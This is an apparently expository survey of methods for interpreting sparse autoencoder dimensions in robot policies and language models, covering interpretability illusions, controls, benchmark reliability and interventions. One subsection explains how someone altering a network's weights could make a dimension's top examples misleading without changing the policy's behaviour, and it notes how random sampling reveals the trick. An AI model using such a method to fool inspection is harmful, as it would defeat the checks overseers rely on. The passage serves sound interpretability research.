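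Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in the Quora questions, where the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. But in the same network, its top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described a historical event, and those from the novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences from neurons, far more often than in the random sets. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Directions chosen at random in the 768-dimensional space gave patterns about as often, in 27 of 33 sets.

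This happens partly because the collections occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore lie at a different edge in each collection. Nearby sentences also tend to be about similar things, so the sentences at any edge often share a topic, whether or not the direction represents it.

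Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a rap lyric was on 56 of the lists. But removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. To find them, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Even 1.9% is far above chance, since five groups in random order would pass the test about 1.7% of the time in one collection and almost never in all four. Most of the patterns were therefore specific to a dataset, but checking the whole range of activation revealed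 some that were not.

The same thing could happen in the sorting game. Suppose a dimension represents "the chosen object is a circle", and a researcher records only episodes played under R2. Every correct circle move goes to bucket 1, so the profile would suggest the name "circle to bucket 1". Episodes played under R1 would suggest "circle to bucket 0". Recording episodes under both rules would show that the bucket varies while the shape stays the same.

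The illusion may be more or less common in SAE dimensions than in BERT's neurons, but the choice of data affects SAEs too. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied SAEs with about 131,000 dimensions per layer. An average of 15% of the dimensions never fired on 10 million tokens from one text collection, compared with only 1% on text closer to the SAEs' training data. If a dimension's usual trigger is missing from the data, the dimension may still fire on something else, and its top examples will then come from those firings.

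### When a few rollouts supply most of the examples

In robotics, the frames that activate a dimension most strongly can all come from a single episode or scene, as they do for the dimensions that Swann and colleagues call memorized. These frames may all show the same object, table, lighting and movement, so someone could name the dimension after any one of those four.

Swann and colleagues classified most dimensions as memorized in every policy they studied:

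| Policy and data | Dimensions | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

DROID is a collection of robot demonstrations recorded in many real environments. The sample analyzed here had 1,545 tasks in 2,000 rollouts, compared with 40 tasks in 1,693 rollouts for LIBERO, which may explain why more of DROID's dimensions are general.

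Memorized dimensions can be easy to interpret. In a separate check, Swann and colleagues examined 120 randomly chosen dimensions by hand and found a recognisable meaning for 95 (79%). Since the classifier labelled so few dimensions as general, most of the 95 were probably memorized. A clear pattern in a dimension's strongest examples is therefore little evidence that it will behave the same way in a new scene.

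The classifier's formula for LIBERO shows how it can miss a general dimension:

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89 · onsets + 1.80 · coverage + 0.52 · magnitude − 0.36 · run length)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the four inputs are the rollout statistics used to build behaviour profiles. Dimension 1939 switches on once, near the start, in 73% of rollouts, whatever the task. Swann and colleagues think it represents the robot's home position, which would make it general. But the classifier gives it a probability of only 0.27 of being general. If it switched on once in every rollout and its other statistics stayed the same, the probability would still be 0.37. The classifier therefore tends to label a dimension as not general if it switches on once per rollout, however many rollouts it appears in.

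In DROID, the classifier also rejected a dimension for grasping lids. The dimension fires in 116 of the 135 rollouts whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, including some where the robot has to open a pot. The lids differ in material and appear in different scenes. The classifier still labeled the dimension memorized, because it fires in only 23% of all rollouts and, when it does fire, stays active for nearly the whole rollout.

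Ahmed and colleagues object more broadly that the large share of memorized dimensions depends on how Swann and colleagues fitted the SAE and named its dimensions. A policy's layer produces a vector for each token, which may be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or part of an action. Swann and colleagues averaged these vectors at each time step before fitting the SAE. With nearly 800 tokens, a quantity present at only one keeps about 1/800 of its strength in the average, whereas a background that fills the image keeps most of its strength. Averaging could therefore favour dimensions that respond to a particular scene.

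MIND fits its SAE to each token's vector separately and names dimensions by a fixed rule, while Swann and colleagues relied on people to inspect the examples. The names that passed MIND's held-out test are good evidence that some of OpenVLA's dimensions are general, but not that most are. In any task suite, at most 59 of the 16,384 dimensions (0.36%) kept a name at new starting states. Swann and colleagues classified 0.45% of OpenVLA's dimensions as general. The two figures measure different things, because MIND can name only the concepts on its list, and an unnamed dimension could still be general.

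Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the instruction's words separate, but still averaged the patches of each camera image. They found evidence of generality in fewer than ten dimensions per layer, and the results were harder to interpret than before. This is some evidence against the idea that averaging hides many general dimensions, but they didn't test keeping the image patches separate. The studies also used SAEs of different sizes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of averaging.

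### When someone has altered the network

Someone with access to a policy's weights could also make its top examples misleading on purpose. Suppose that a dimension fires on 2,500 circle decisions, with an activation of at most 4. The attacker picks 64 decisions in which the policy moves a red square, then changes the layer's vector as follows:

h′ = h + 10 · t · u

Here u is the dimension's direction, and t is 1 on the 64 chosen decisions and 0 everywhere else. The change raises the dimension's activation by about 10 on those decisions. If the next layer subtracts 10 · t · u before using the vector, the policy makes exactly the same moves as before. The top-64 list now contains only red squares, although circles still account for 2,500 of the 2,564 firings, or 97.5%.

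A random sample of the firings would show that the dimension mostly responds to circles, but a sample of 20 would contain no red squares about 60% of the time. A researcher who looked at both the strongest firings and a random sample would see the conflict. The attack also works only if the researcher's recordings include the boards that the attacker chose.

### Sampling the full range and near misses

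The most direct way to correct a misleading top-k list is to sample weaker firings too. For the invented dimension with 2,000 firings, a researcher could examine 25 decisions from each of the four activation bands. Weighting each band's share of circles by the number of decisions in the band gives the correct figure of about 50%. An unweighted average would give about 70%, because it counts the 64 strongest decisions as much as the 1,000 weakest.

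Broader samples do not always produce better descriptions. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 texts on which an SAE dimension fired and asked it to describe the dimension. When they used only the strongest examples, the descriptions were often concise and accurate for those examples but did not fit the weaker ones. When they drew equal numbers from ten levels of activation, some descriptions became too broad to be useful. Descriptions based on random samples covered more kinds of example but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well.

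The researcher also needs decisions on which the dimension does not fire. Random ones are often too easy. If a dimension seems to mean "circle to bucket 1", a triangle going to bucket 3 differs in both shape and bucket, so it cannot show which of them matters. A near miss changes as little as possible:

| Near miss for "circle to bucket 1 as an opening move" | Possible meaning if the dimension also fires |
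|---|---|
| Circle to bucket 0 as an opening move | The policy has chosen a circle |
| Star to bucket 1 as an opening move | The policy has chosen bucket 1 |
| Square to bucket 0 under R2 | The policy is following R2 |
| Circle to bucket 1 later in an R2 episode | The move itself, whether or not it is a probe |

The policy may rarely make the first two moves on its own, because it seems to prefer opening with R2. A researcher could write these moves into the policy's input, as with the forced openings, and record the activation. But if the dimension fires at the bucket marker, before the bucket appears in the input, the researcher would have to find cases where the policy makes these moves on its own.

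### Testing a description on new examples

A written description is useful if it predicts when the dimension fires. Paulo and colleagues call one way to measure this detection scoring:

1. Collect examples on which the dimension fires and others on which it does not, leaving out those used to write the description.
2. Give a language model the description and the examples, but not the activations.
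3. Ask the model to judge which examples activate the dimension.
4. Compare its answers with the real activations.

Including examples on which the dimension does not fire penalises descriptions that are too broad, and including weak firings penalises those that are too narrow. The model judges a whole passage, so it does not have to find the exact word that activates the dimension. Paulo and colleagues therefore also use fuzzing, which tests whether a model can tell which words in a passage activate the dimension. For a robot, a description judged only on whole clips could score well without distinguishing the moment when the gripper closes from the approach just before it.

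Detection is one of several automatic tests. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also lists methods that predict the strength of each activation, check whether the dimension fires on new text generated from the description, or measure the dimension's effect on the model's output.

Rogers and colleagues used detection scoring to test their descriptions of OpenVLA's outcome-associated dimensions. The vision-language model had written each description from a dimension's three strongest clips in one task and one successful demonstration. A second model judged new clips using only the description. Across the 12 dimension-task pairs, the average AUROC was 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.87).

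For comparison, they gave the second model a description of a different dimension for the same clips. The average AUROC was 0.58, slightly above chance. This control matters because descriptions of robot movements can be so similar that one fits several dimensions. The results for individual dimensions varied a lot:

| Dimension and task | Description | AUROC | AUROC with another dimension's description |
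|---|---|---|---|
| 748, book | Lifting the book and carrying it to the caddy | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 132, book | Placing the book in the caddy and releasing it | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 35, two moka pots | Moving the empty arm into the workspace | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 850, two moka pots | Moving the open gripper towards a moka pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Dimension 748's description is accurate and specific. Dimension 132's is accurate, but another dimension's description works almost as well. Dimension 35's description does little better than guessing, and it beats the alternative only because the alternative is so poor.

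The score of 0.42 for dimension 850 means that its description fits the low-activation clips slightly better than the high-activation ones. Rogers and colleagues estimate an uncertainty of about ±0.2 for each score, so this result alone is consistent with chance. The alternative description scored 0.95, which suggests that the dimension does have a recognisable meaning in these clips, but the description scoring 0.42 doesn't capture it.

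A low detection score can therefore result from a poor description or from a dimension with no simple meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that tests based on written explanations make it hard to tell these causes apart.

Overall, the evidence from OpenVLA is encouraging but limited. The correct description beat the alternative for 11 of the 12 pairs, by an average of 0.17. The 95% interval for that average is 0.10 to 0.24 if only the choice of clips varies, but −0.01 to 0.35 if the choice of dimensions and tasks varies too. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses.

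### Asking people about more than the strongest inputs

Human ratings can have the same weakness as top-k lists. In many studies, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether a description matches them. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead test whether a description matches the activation of a neuron in a vision network across all input images.

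Their score is the correlation between activation and the presence of the described concept:

ρ = average of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σₐ · σ꜀)

For each image, a is the neuron's activation and c is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise. Bars denote averages, and σₐ and σ꜀ are the standard deviations. A description scores poorly if the neuron often fires on images without the concept or often fails to fire on images that contain it.

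Asking people to label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron, with three raters per image, according to an early version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). Labeling a random sample costs less but works badly for rare concepts. If 50 of 10,000 images contain lizards, a random sample of 100 will usually include no lizards.

The researchers therefore use a separate vision model to guess which images contain the concept. They are more likely to show raters images that will strongly affect the correlation, such as those where the neuron is very active and the concept is probably present. They correct for this by weighting the images, so one that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts a tenth as much. This cut the number of images needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about 13.

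Rating errors are another problem for rare concepts. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time in the early version's test with clear concepts. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, a single rater with that error rate would correctly say yes to about 87 of them but wrongly say yes to about 1,287 others. A majority vote of three raters would help, but an image with two yes votes and one no would still have only a 6% probability of containing the concept. With three yes votes, the probability would be 75%. Oikarinen and colleagues use this kind of calculation to combine ratings, which cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

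Oikarinen and colleagues then compared several methods for describing neurons. Two recent methods that use language models, MAIA and DnD, did not beat simpler ones. They attribute this partly to focusing on highly activating images, which made the descriptions too specific, and partly to uneven quality. Even the best method had an average correlation of about 0.2. Single neurons often mix several meanings, so SAE dimensions might be easier to describe, but this study did not test that.

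### When the strongest examples are useful

Top examples are still a good place to start. They are easy to find once the activations are saved, and they can suggest names that nobody has put on a list. MIND can name a dimension "opening probe" only if a researcher has already included that concept, but someone looking at four boards from the start of an episode might think of the name immediately.

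Swann and colleagues used top examples as one step in labelling dimensions by hand. They looked for events that the rollouts with the strongest activations had in common, but labelled a dimension as general only if its activations also matched those events in other rollouts and its statistics covered a large part of the dataset. They left out ambiguous dimensions.

The strongest examples may be enough to name a dimension with a single meaning, such as one that fires only on circles at every level of activation. They cannot show on their own that the dimension has a single meaning, but a small random sample can give useful evidence. If twenty independent firings chosen at random were all on circles, that would support the claim that circles make up more than 86% of the dimension's firings on similar recordings. In the sorting game, no sample is needed for shapes and buckets, because the log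 records both for every decision.

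## Whether the match comes from the policy or from the method

A description can predict when a dimension fires on new decisions without describing anything the policy learned. With thousands of dimensions, dozens of concepts and several firing levels, a search has many chances to find a match by coincidence. The vectors also carry traces of the input, such as the shapes on the board, whether or not the policy has learned to use them. To measure these effects, researchers repeat the whole procedure in settings where no match should reflect anything the policy learned, and count the matches.

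### What each control removes

| Control | What the researcher changes | What an equally good match would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Concept labels go to the wrong decisions | The search succeeds by chance, or the concept is nearly always true |
| Random directions | Random directions replace the SAE's | Almost any direction carries the concept |
| Raw coordinates or neurons | The policy's own units replace the SAE's dimensions | The SAE adds little |
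| Untrained copy of the policy | Random weights replace the learned ones | The concept comes from the input or the architecture |
| SAE with frozen random parts | Fitting can no longer adjust part of the SAE | The score does not depend on what the SAE learned |

Refitting the SAE from a second random start is a different kind of check, because here a match between the two fits is the desired result. A dimension that appears from only one start depends partly on chance.

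In robot data, neighbouring frames usually share a label, so a long run of firings can overlap a long run of a concept by luck. Shuffling the labels of single frames breaks up these runs and makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Swapping labels between whole rollouts keeps the runs intact.

Held-out data also removes most chance matches, but a comparison with random directions is still needed. If circles shift the policy's vector one way, any random direction slightly aligned with that shift will respond to circles, including on new decisions. The best of 8,720 random directions in the sorting game's 256-number vectors would have a cosine of about 0.24 with any given direction. With 73,728 random directions in 2,304-number vectors, as in one language-model study below, the best cosine would be about 0.09, so the problem is greater in small networks.

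An untrained policy plays differently from a trained one, which would change the labels as well as the vectors. The researcher can keep the labels the same by feeding the trained policy's recorded games to the untrained copy. In the sorting game, those records include the earlier verdicts, so even the untrained copy's vectors might contain information about whether the game rejected the last move.

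Tan and colleagues report none of these controls for the sorting game, so the evidence on them comes from synthetic data, language models and robots.

### A test with known directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built data from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They then fitted four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of dimensions and the correct number active at once.

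When all directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these designs matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each vector, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

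This can happen because the directions' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, so the most common 8% of directions made up about 55% of all appearances. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare directions. In a robot policy, the rare events might include a dropped object, which someone studying failures would want to find.

The result does not apply directly to the sorting game or to MIND, because both use the plain sparsity penalty, which was not among the four designs. The synthetic quantities were also independent, while real ones tend to occur together.

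### Autoencoders that cannot learn their directions

Korznikov and colleagues also fitted SAEs to Google's language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen at their random starting values or kept close to them. With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random. With a soft-frozen decoder, fitting can change each direction, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each dimension stay random, and fitting adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

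The frozen SAEs scored close to the fully trained ones on three tests. Detection scoring, which measures interpretability, gave an accuracy of 0.87 for the frozen SAEs and 0.90 for the trained ones. For detecting a concept from the single best dimension, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For editing one fact about something (such as the country Paris is in) without changing others, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

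These figures take the best frozen variant separately for each test. The results for one SAE design show what each variant keeps:

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one dimension | Concept detection, five dimensions | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
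| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No frozen variant does as well as the trained SAE at both detecting and editing concepts. The soft-frozen decoder does as well only at editing, and the frozen decoder only at detection. Across three layers from two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons of single-dimension detection and editing.

Guessing would give a detection accuracy of 0.5. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that and the SAE with a frozen decoder scores 0.19 above it, so most of the improvement over guessing does not depend on learned directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of dimensions, some will correlate with any concept by chance. This affects every score that picks the best dimension for a concept, including the coverage score from the board-game studies.

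The editing score has a similar baseline. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. In the other two layers, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly separate good SAEs from bad ones there.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

The detection and editing tests come from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran SAEBench five times on one SAE, fitted to the same layer of Gemma-2-2B as the SAEs in the table, and used the variation between runs to calculate how far apart two single-run scores must be to differ reliably. The threshold was 0.035 for single-dimension detection and 0.016 for automated descriptions. A gap between detection scores of 0.72 and 0.69 could therefore be noise, but a gap between description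 scores of 0.90 and 0.87 probably is not.

Some tests, such as Spurious Correlation Removal, had worse problems. This test trains a classifier on data where two facts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the dimensions for the unwanted fact and measures how much the bias falls. Chanin used synthetic data to build a perfect SAE from the true directions, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 dimensions at a time, scores also fell as the SAEs trained for longer.

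Concept detection did better, especially with 113 datasets instead of five. But its scores can approach the maximum before an SAE's directions closely match the true ones. On the synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting a single true feature from 16 dimensions, although the SAEs' directions had average cosine similarities of only 0.56 to 0.79 with the true ones.

Similar scores for trained and frozen SAEs can mean that the two are equally good or that the test is too insensitive to tell them apart. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs.

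### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted SAEs to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. For the largest models, fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions.

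A further control replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell to near chance, so the SAEs needed consistent input but not a trained network.

In the trained models, the strongest examples of a dimension covered a wider range of words in later layers, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few words. An easily verified description, such as "fires on the word *bucket*", can therefore be true even of a network that has learned nothing.

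*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with a language model's own neurons. On Gemma-2-2B, the neurons detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.827, while an SAE reached 0.846. The neurons of a randomly initialised model reached 0.798.

Chess models gave the opposite result, with much higher SAE coverage for the trained model than for one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are sparse and line up closely with its words. It may also matter that a word is in the input, whereas a network has to compute a knight's position from a list of moves. The sorting game has both kinds of concept, since the shapes on the board are in the input but the policy has to infer the rule.

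### MIND's controls on robot policies

Ahmed and colleagues applied MIND's naming rule, which requires a precision of at least 0.9 on held-out episodes, to most of these controls. On OpenVLA, they could not name any concept using raw coordinates, neurons, random directions, shuffled labels or the SAE of an untrained copy. In the untrained copy's SAE, 84% of the dimensions never fired.

The controls did better on π0.5. These are the numbers of distinct concepts named in one task from each LIBERO suite:

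| Suite | SAE dimensions | Raw coordinates | Random directions | Named only by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 53 | 16 | 11 | 36 |
| Goal | 48 | 14 | 8 | 32 |
| Object | 42 | 16 | 8 | 28 |
| Spatial | 50 | 13 | 8 | 37 |

The SAE had four dimensions for every raw coordinate, which gave it an advantage because a concept counts if even one unit is named for it. The naming rule may also suit sparse codes better, because it only tries firing thresholds up to 0.3 of a unit's maximum. Suppose a concept is true on 10% of frames, and a raw coordinate averages 4 on those frames and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 7. At the highest threshold allowed, 2.1, the coordinate's precision is about 86%, which is too low for it to be named. At a threshold of 3, its precision would be 99% and its recall 84%. A fairer control would use the best threshold for each unit,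 chosen on the naming data.

This probably does not explain the OpenVLA result, at least for neurons. Ahmed and colleagues compared the best SAE dimension with the best neuron for 30 concept-layer pairs. The SAE dimension did better in 29 of them, typically with about three times the precision, so most of the neurons fell well short.

Ahmed and colleagues used linear probes on a copy of π0.5 for a physical robot and on an untrained control. In the action expert, the part of the policy that produces movements, the median AUROC was at least 0.997 with training and 0.51 without it. In the backbone, which processes the images and the instruction, the difference was smaller, 0.998 compared with 0.87. The untrained backbone still receives the camera image and the joint readings, so a probe can recover much of the robot's state even though the backbone has learned nothing.

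### Why the verdicts differ

The language-model benchmarks compare average scores, while MIND counts the concepts that pass a strict threshold. Suppose a concept is true on 10% of frames, and a dimension correctly classifies 72% of the positive frames and 72% of the negative ones, matching the trained SAE's average. The dimension's precision would be 0.072/(0.072 + 0.252), or 22%. With the frozen SAE's average of 69%, the precision would be 20%. Both are far below MIND's floor of 90%. Two SAEs with similar averages could therefore contain very different numbers of dimensions that pass it.

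The baselines differ too. MIND's random directions have no fitted encoder, whereas the frozen decoder is paired with an encoder that learns when to use each random direction. MIND's controls do not include an SAE with frozen parts, so they don't show whether one would also pass the naming rule on OpenVLA. Testing this would be the most direct way to compare the two lines of research.

The kind of concept may also matter. A language model with random weights can pass along the identity of a word, but "bowl grasped" depends on how the gripper and the bowl are related in an image. We expect an untrained policy to have more trouble capturing that relation.

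### Where raw coordinates do nearly as well

The SAE's advantage shrinks close to the action output. For LingBot-VLA's action expert, Ahmed and colleagues counted decision and state concepts separately, and fitted the SAE from two random starts:

| Units | Lifting a pot: decisions | Lifting a pot: states | Pressing a bell: decisions | Pressing a bell: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, first start | 28 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
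| SAE, second start | 29 | 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Raw coordinates, when high | 25 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Raw coordinates, when low | 18 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Random directions | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

For lifting the pot, the SAE matches more than twice as many states as the raw coordinates do, but only a few more decisions. Combining the high and low coordinates might close the gap in decisions, since each may match concepts that the other doesn't. For pressing the bell, the first SAE matches 11 decisions and random directions match 10.

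On the physical robot, π0.5 turns random noise into a sequence of movements over ten steps. Decisions are easy to read there because the action expert's input is already close to the finished movements by the last step, and 57–59% of the variance in its vectors is copied from them. For the hand command, the direction with the most variance separates the cases perfectly (AUROC 1.00), so any random direction that partly overlaps it carries some of the same information.

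This matters most for concepts that hold throughout the action sequence, such as keeping the hand open. In the pot-and-lid task, 61 SAE dimensions matched 22 such concepts, while random directions matched 21. A match between a dimension and an imminent action is therefore weak evidence for the SAE when the vectors come from near the output.

### Finding the same dimensions again

On OpenVLA, two SAEs fitted from different random starts shared 81–83% of their named dimensions, and 73% of the shared ones had the same name. On the physical robot, a second start recovered 86–100% of the dimensions whose names had held, and 84–91% of the recovered dimensions kept their names. But stability varies. On the bell task, a new start raised the number of decisions named from 11 to 19.

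These percentages cover only named dimensions, which have shown a consistent meaning over at least 50 firings. Stability can be lower across all of an SAE's dimensions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted 96 SAEs to one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random start. They counted a dimension as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a dimension with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a dimension reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most dimensions reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

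The unstable dimensions fired less often, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable dimensions as stable ones, to make up for their rarer firing, still damaged the reconstruction much less. But the unstable dimensions were not pure noise, since those from different starts covered much the same region of the vector space, as two sets of axes can cover the same plane. A group of dimensions in such a region may be meaningful even if the name given to any one of them is arbitrary.

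The sparsity setting also affects how many dimensions are stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of dimensions were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

Even perfect stability would not show that the policy uses a dimension, because every start shares the same data and loss. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that activations contain patterns from the data that the network may not use. In the sorting game, the number of objects falls as the board clears. An SAE might learn a dimension for "three objects left" from every start, and its name would still fit in new games, even if the policy chose its moves without using that number.

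### An autoencoder trained to predict the action

The sorting game's SAE has a built-in reason to match actions, which is the action-score term in its loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β (z₁ + … + zₘ) + 0.1 · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

Tan and colleagues fitted the SAE together with G, a linear layer that predicts the policy's action scores ℓ from the code z. These scores determine which bucket the policy is likely to choose, so matching the dimensions to the chosen bucket tests them on something the SAE learned to predict. Testing on new samples does not remove this circularity, because the bucket depends on the scores there too.

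The vectors add to the problem because, at the bucket marker, they must contain information about the coming choice. Perfect recall for buckets is therefore unsurprising, and the lower recall for shapes is more informative.

The extra term could also discourage a code made up only of separate shape and rule dimensions. Suppose each dimension has a fixed activation when it is on. The linear layer can then only add a contribution from the shape to one from the rule. Let Dₖ be how much more R1 adds to bucket k's score than R2 does. The policy's choices would require:

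- circles: D₀ > D₁
- stars: D₁ > D₃
- triangles: D₃ > D₂
- squares: D₂ > D₀

Together, these would make D₀ greater than itself, which is impossible. To predict the moves, the code needs dimensions for buckets or for combinations such as "circle under R2". The code could still contain a rule dimension, but the action term makes the SAE less likely to learn one.

Apollo Research recommend using information about how the network computes with its activations, so that the dimensions reflect more than patterns in the data. The extra term for predicting action scores is one simple way to do this, but the resulting match with actions cannot serve as independent evidence.

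The most direct check would be to fit the SAE again without the action term and compare the scores. The term's effect depends on both its factor of 0.1 and how large the action scores are relative to the vectors. A researcher could also score the policy's 256 raw coordinates to see how much of the match was present without an SAE.

### When a good reconstruction breaks the policy

An SAE can pass these controls and still leave out something the policy needs. To test this, Jin and colleagues replaced the vectors at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions while the robot worked. Jin and colleagues ran ten attempts at each LIBERO task:

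| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success with original vectors | Success with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

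At layer 16, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, yet OpenVLA failed every attempt. π0.5 worked normally with less accurate reconstructions.

Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the policies produce actions. OpenVLA divides each of seven action values into 256 bins, so a small error can move a value into the wrong bin, and errors build up as the robot moves. In most failures, the actions shrank to almost nothing, and the policy stayed stuck because the camera image stopped changing. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which seem to tolerate small errors better.

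The variance figure may also be misleading. Ahmed and colleagues left out two tokens in every OpenVLA input because their vectors were far longer than the rest. Without those tokens, their SAE for layer 20 left 19.5% of the variance unexplained on one suite, compared with 0.1–0.2% for Jin and colleagues' SAEs at layers 16 and 24. If two of 300 vectors were 400 times as long as the others, an SAE could reconstruct those two, set the rest to zero, and still explain about 99.9% of the variance. A few very long vectors might therefore account for much of the apparent accuracy of Jin and colleagues' SAEs, although the two studies' SAEs also differ in other ways.

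Precision and recall depend only on when a dimension fires, so a dimension's name can be right even if the SAE fails to reconstruct the vector. But a concept missing from the code may still be present in the part of the vector it missed.

The same test would be easy to score in the sorting game. A perfect policy averages half a rejected move per board. A policy that chose buckets at random would average four attempts per object, and so 27 rejected moves per board. Running the policy on its SAE's reconstructions would show where its average falls between those two figures.

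## Testing whether the policy acts through the dimension

Running a policy on its SAE's reconstructions tests all the dimensions at once. To find out whether the policy acts through a particular dimension, a researcher has to change that dimension and see whether the actions change. Precision and recall are not enough to establish this, because a dimension can track an action perfectly without helping to produce it.

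Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a minimal example. Their network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and combines them into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The values h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so they have the same precision and recall for any concept. But setting h₁ to another number does not change the output, because only h₃ contributes to it. A dimension in a robot policy could be like h₁ if it records a movement that the policy has already chosen, or if it responds to a view that usually comes just before the gripper closes.

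### Clamping, scaling and zeroing

Clamping fixes a dimension's activation at a chosen value c, whatever the input. If the rest of the vector stays the same, the new vector is:

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ) · uᵢ

Here zᵢ is the current activation and uᵢ is the dimension's direction. In MIND, Ahmed and colleagues set c to 1.5 times the highest activation the dimension reached during fitting, and use that value at every step. For a dimension with a maximum activation of 4, c is 6, so the clamp adds 5uᵢ when the activation is 1 and 6uᵢ when it is 0.

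Scaling multiplies the current activation by a factor s. Jin and colleagues decode the code before and after this change, and add only the difference to the policy's vector:

h′ = h + Decoder(z′) − Decoder(z) = h + (s − 1) · zᵢ · uᵢ

Setting s = 0 zeroes the dimension, s = 1 changes nothing, and larger values amplify it. Adding the difference preserves the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This matters for OpenVLA, which fails more often when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions, even with no dimension changed.

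Zeroing a dimension tests whether the policy needs it when it is active. It has no effect when the dimension is already at zero. Clamping the dimension to a high value tests whether high activation is enough to change the action, including in situations where the dimension would normally be inactive.

Any large change to a vector might disturb a policy, so both methods need controls. Ahmed and colleagues clamp other active dimensions to 1.5 times their own maxima, and separately add a random direction of the same length as the original change. Jin and colleagues match the length at every step. If the SAE edit would turn h into h̃, they instead apply

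h′ = h − δ · v, where δ = ‖h̃ − h‖

and v is a direction of length one that does not come from the SAE, such as a single raw coordinate.

### MIND's clamps on OpenVLA

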